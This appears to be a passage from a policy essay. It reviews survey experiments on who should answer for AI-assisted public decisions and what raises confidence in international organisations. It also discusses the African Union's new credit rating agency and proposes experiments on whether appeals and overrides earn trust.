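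*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in China on who should answer for decisions involving AI. The 978 participants imagined that software had calculated their welfare payment and that staff had confirmed it. The researchers varied who had to explain mistakes (the AI system, its developers or the officials using it) and who held that party to account (political leaders, experts or citizens).

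Participants trusted the arrangement most when officials had to explain themselves and when citizens did the supervising, but the differences were small. Making officials answerable instead of developers raised trust by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and having citizens supervise instead of political leaders raised it by about 0.1. Expert supervisors earned no more trust than political leaders, which counts against proposals for an expert appeal panel, though Wang and colleagues suspect that Chinese participants saw experts as close to the government. The story participants read included no mistake, and people might care more about supervision after one.

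*AI in the Public Eye* reports another national experiment, which varied human involvement directly. The 932 Finnish civil servants in the study considered automated assessments in child welfare considerably more legitimate if a human took part and if the authority disclosed the use of an algorithm. They may have preferred human involvement partly because it preserves work for civil servants.

Ordinary citizens also prefer human decision-makers. When researchers presented ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries, a strong majority in each country wanted a human to decide. Telling people about the human's expertise raised that majority by only about three percentage points. Much of the preference therefore seems to exist before people know whether the human is competent.

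These experiments show that people like to see a human involved, but none compared participants who could appeal the human's decision with participants who could not. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 58 earlier studies whose data on perceived fairness came almost entirely from Western democracies, but many of the governments that depend on debt ratings or drought payouts are elsewhere.

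### Confidence in international organisations

Dellmuth and colleagues studied confidence in international bodies directly, surveying about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Most participants read one favourable sentence about the IMF or about the UN's work on either military conflicts or climate change, then rated their confidence in that organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything.

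| What participants read | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| The organisation's actions strengthen democracy | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 |

Both procedure and results mattered, and the estimates are too close to rank with much certainty. Dellmuth and colleagues consider the effects substantial because the largest is about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group. They also expect repeated exposure to have more effect than a single sentence. That may be right, but participants gave their ratings immediately after reading, and the effect could have faded by the next day.

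The sentences could raise confidence without being true. One version said that all countries have an equal say in UN decisions on military conflicts, although the Security Council's five permanent members can veto them. Across the three organisations, the claim of an equal say still raised confidence by about a quarter of a point. An organisation could presumably raise confidence in the same way by advertising an appeal procedure that rarely helps anyone.

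Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, extended the work to four regional bodies, including the African Union and the EU. Information about procedures and results again changed people's views, but more qualities mattered for the global organisations than for the regional ones. An appeal process that improves the IMF's reputation might therefore improve the African Union's less.

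These surveys asked citizens, who don't decide whether their government complies. Another survey experiment asked more than 900 officials of 35 international organisations what makes member states comply. In their view, strong enforcement and fair decision-making procedures achieved more than monitoring or producing knowledge. This is the closest evidence on compliance, and it supports the view that fair procedures help. But the officials were judging member states' behaviour rather than their own, and they have an interest in seeing their organisations as fair. A better test would measure whether governments comply.

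### Africa's own credit rating agency

A credit rating is a grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, and borrowers with poor grades usually pay more interest. Three private companies, S&P Global, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the market. Their analysts use models, but committees of people decide the ratings. A finance ministry can argue with the analysts, but no outside appeals body can order a company to change a country's grade.

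African leaders have long accused the three companies of treating the continent unfairly. On 7 October 2026, the African Union launched an alternative in Mauritius, the Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA). This was eight years after the Union first endorsed the idea, according to allAfrica's *African Union to Launch Continent's First Credit Rating Agency in Mauritius* (2026). The launch was also late, as allAfrica's *African Credit Rating Agency to Launch September 2025* had forecast the first rating of a government by early 2026.

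Private backers fund the Africa Credit Rating Agency, and governments can't own shares in it. It plans to focus first on local-currency debt, according to Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit*. It should also reach countries that have no rating to dispute, because only 32 African states are rated by the big three agencies, according to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026).

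Political agreement that the existing ratings are biased is stronger than the evidence. In UNECA's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026), Hanan Morsy, a senior official at the UN's economic commission for Africa, cites an estimate that persistent risk premiums cost the continent about $75 billion a year in excess interest. But whether interest is "excess" depends on what a fair rate would be, and lenders may also charge more for reasons unrelated to the ratings. Some of the risk was real, since Ghana and Zambia both had to restructure their debts. Bias is still possible, because a risky country can get a worse rating than it deserves.

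A direct test would compare countries with the same grade. If African governments defaulted less often than others with that grade, the agencies would have been too harsh on them. But there are few cases to compare. Suppose 20 African and 20 other countries share a grade, and over five years one African country defaults and two of the others do. The African default rate would be half that of the others, which looks like bias. But if the true risk were 10% for every country, there would still be a 39% chance of at most one default among the 20 African ones, so the result would give neither side much reason to change its view.

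The Institute for Security Studies' *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?* raises the objection that, with AfCRA, Africa would be "marking its own homework". AfCRA's ban on government shareholders is a sensible but incomplete answer. If its private shareholders included banks that hold a lot of African government debt, those banks would also gain from generous ratings.

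African governments think their present credit ratings are too low, whereas investors need to know that Africa's new credit rating agency (AfCRA) will give a low rating when a country deserves one. *Investors will have the final say on Africa's new credit rating agency* (Orucho, 2026) treats investors' trust as decisive. Investors will probably learn more about whether to trust AfCRA from its first downgrade of an important African government than from its ownership rules.

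The agency's supporters make fairly modest claims for it. At its launch, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the African Union Commission, complained of risk assessments driven by "political considerations", but he also said that the agency would complement the big three rating agencies and would not by itself make borrowing much cheaper. Because it only offers a second opinion, it can't correct a mistake in another agency's rating. A bank whose lending rules refer to a Moody's rating would still have to use that rating.

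An independent appeal probably would not have made the new agency unnecessary. It could correct an outdated revenue figure, but the African Union's complaint is about how the companies judge a whole continent, and an appeal can't help a country without a rating. An appeal might still have removed some of the grievances that made the project popular.

The African Development Bank launched a less ambitious scheme in November 2026. It offers governments training, practical tools and advice on dealing with rating agencies, and aims to improve the information behind the ratings (allAfrica's *AfDB Launches Initiative to Strengthen Africa's Sovereign Credit Rating Capacity* (2026)). This could help sooner, since investors already use the ratings it tries to improve. But if the agencies are prejudiced, better data will have only a limited effect.

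An appeal has the advantage of requiring a government to say what is wrong with a decision. Governments that distrust a decision can also refuse to recognise it, as Russia and China did with the return of UN sanctions on Iran, or complain to the institution's leaders, as some did over the Doing Business rankings.

### Why review might not earn trust

Review may only reassure people. In the EU budget experiment, politicians' involvement raised the ratings without changing the budget, and bail judges who overrode an algorithm mostly made the results worse. If an organisation judges its appeal procedure by how satisfied people are, the easiest way to improve it is to write friendlier refusal letters. A procedure that only reassures does more harm than one everybody knows is useless, because a reassured government stops looking for the error.

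Overrides can also reduce trust. When officials change one country's score, other governments may suspect a favour even if the reason was good. After what happened with the trafficking tiers, they would have some grounds for suspicion. Keeping overrides secret hides the honest ones along with the suspicious ones, and makes suspicion much worse if they are later revealed. Publishing the reasons should help, but none of the experiments above tested that.

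Or people may mainly care whether they win. In the wind turbine study, each extra point of support for wind power on a five-point scale went with a rise of almost half a point in perceived fairness, while replacing the citizens' council with AI made almost no difference. The researchers did not assign people their opinions at random, so this doesn't prove that liking the outcome caused the better rating. But it fits earlier research, which Dellmuth and Tallberg cite, showing that people judge institutions partly by whether they like the results.

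If trust depends on winning, an appeals body could become more popular with the governments that appeal by granting more appeals. Under a fixed budget, this would take money from governments that don't appeal.

### Measurements that would tell these apart

An experiment could separate reassurance from the effect of winning. Researchers would ask officials from finance ministries to imagine that their country had applied for a grant. They would vary the final result, whether the country could appeal, and what the officials knew about the appeal's record. The answers might look like this invented example, which shows average trust from 0 to 10:

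| | Grant approved | Grant refused |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Appeal, record unknown | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Appeal that corrected 1 in 10 known errors | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Appeal that corrected 8 in 10 known errors | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Without an appeal, a refusal lowers trust by 3 points. Among officials whose country lost, an appeal with an unknown record adds back 0.8 points. This gain is only reassurance, since they don't know whether the appeal works. It disappears when they learn that the appeal rarely corrects anything, and doubles when they learn that its record is good. With answers like these, publishing the record would bring officials' trust closer to what the decisions deserve. If trust were instead the same whether the record was unknown, poor or good (the last three figures in the right-hand column), it would mean that officials value having an appeal whether or not it works.

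A similar experiment could test whether people suspect favouritism. All participants would read the same written reason for an override, but only some would be told that the country is an ally of the organisation's largest donor. If trust fell only in that group, the researchers could check whether publishing the original score beside the new one reduces the loss of trust.

Real organisations have too few appeals for neat experiments, but they can still measure the three kinds of trust separately. They can measure belief with an anonymous survey of officials, which should report losing governments' answers separately because winners will usually be content.

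Compliance is more useful as evidence of trust when refusing would bring little penalty. A government that obeys a ruling to avoid losing money may simply be afraid. But if a government keeps sending the organisation data voluntarily after losing an appeal, it probably sees some value in the relationship.

Determining whether decisions are trustworthy requires an independent check of a random sample, including decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose 20 out of 100 scores are wrong, but only five of the affected governments appeal, and four win. The appeals body could report that 80% of appeals succeeded, while 16 of the 20 errors remain. Surveys would not reveal the remaining errors if the other governments never learned that their scores were wrong.

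An organisation that publishes such a check may lose some trust at first, because people will learn of errors they didn't know about. Another organisation that checks nothing could look better for years. Donors who compare the two should therefore ask how each one looks for errors before they ask how many it has found.
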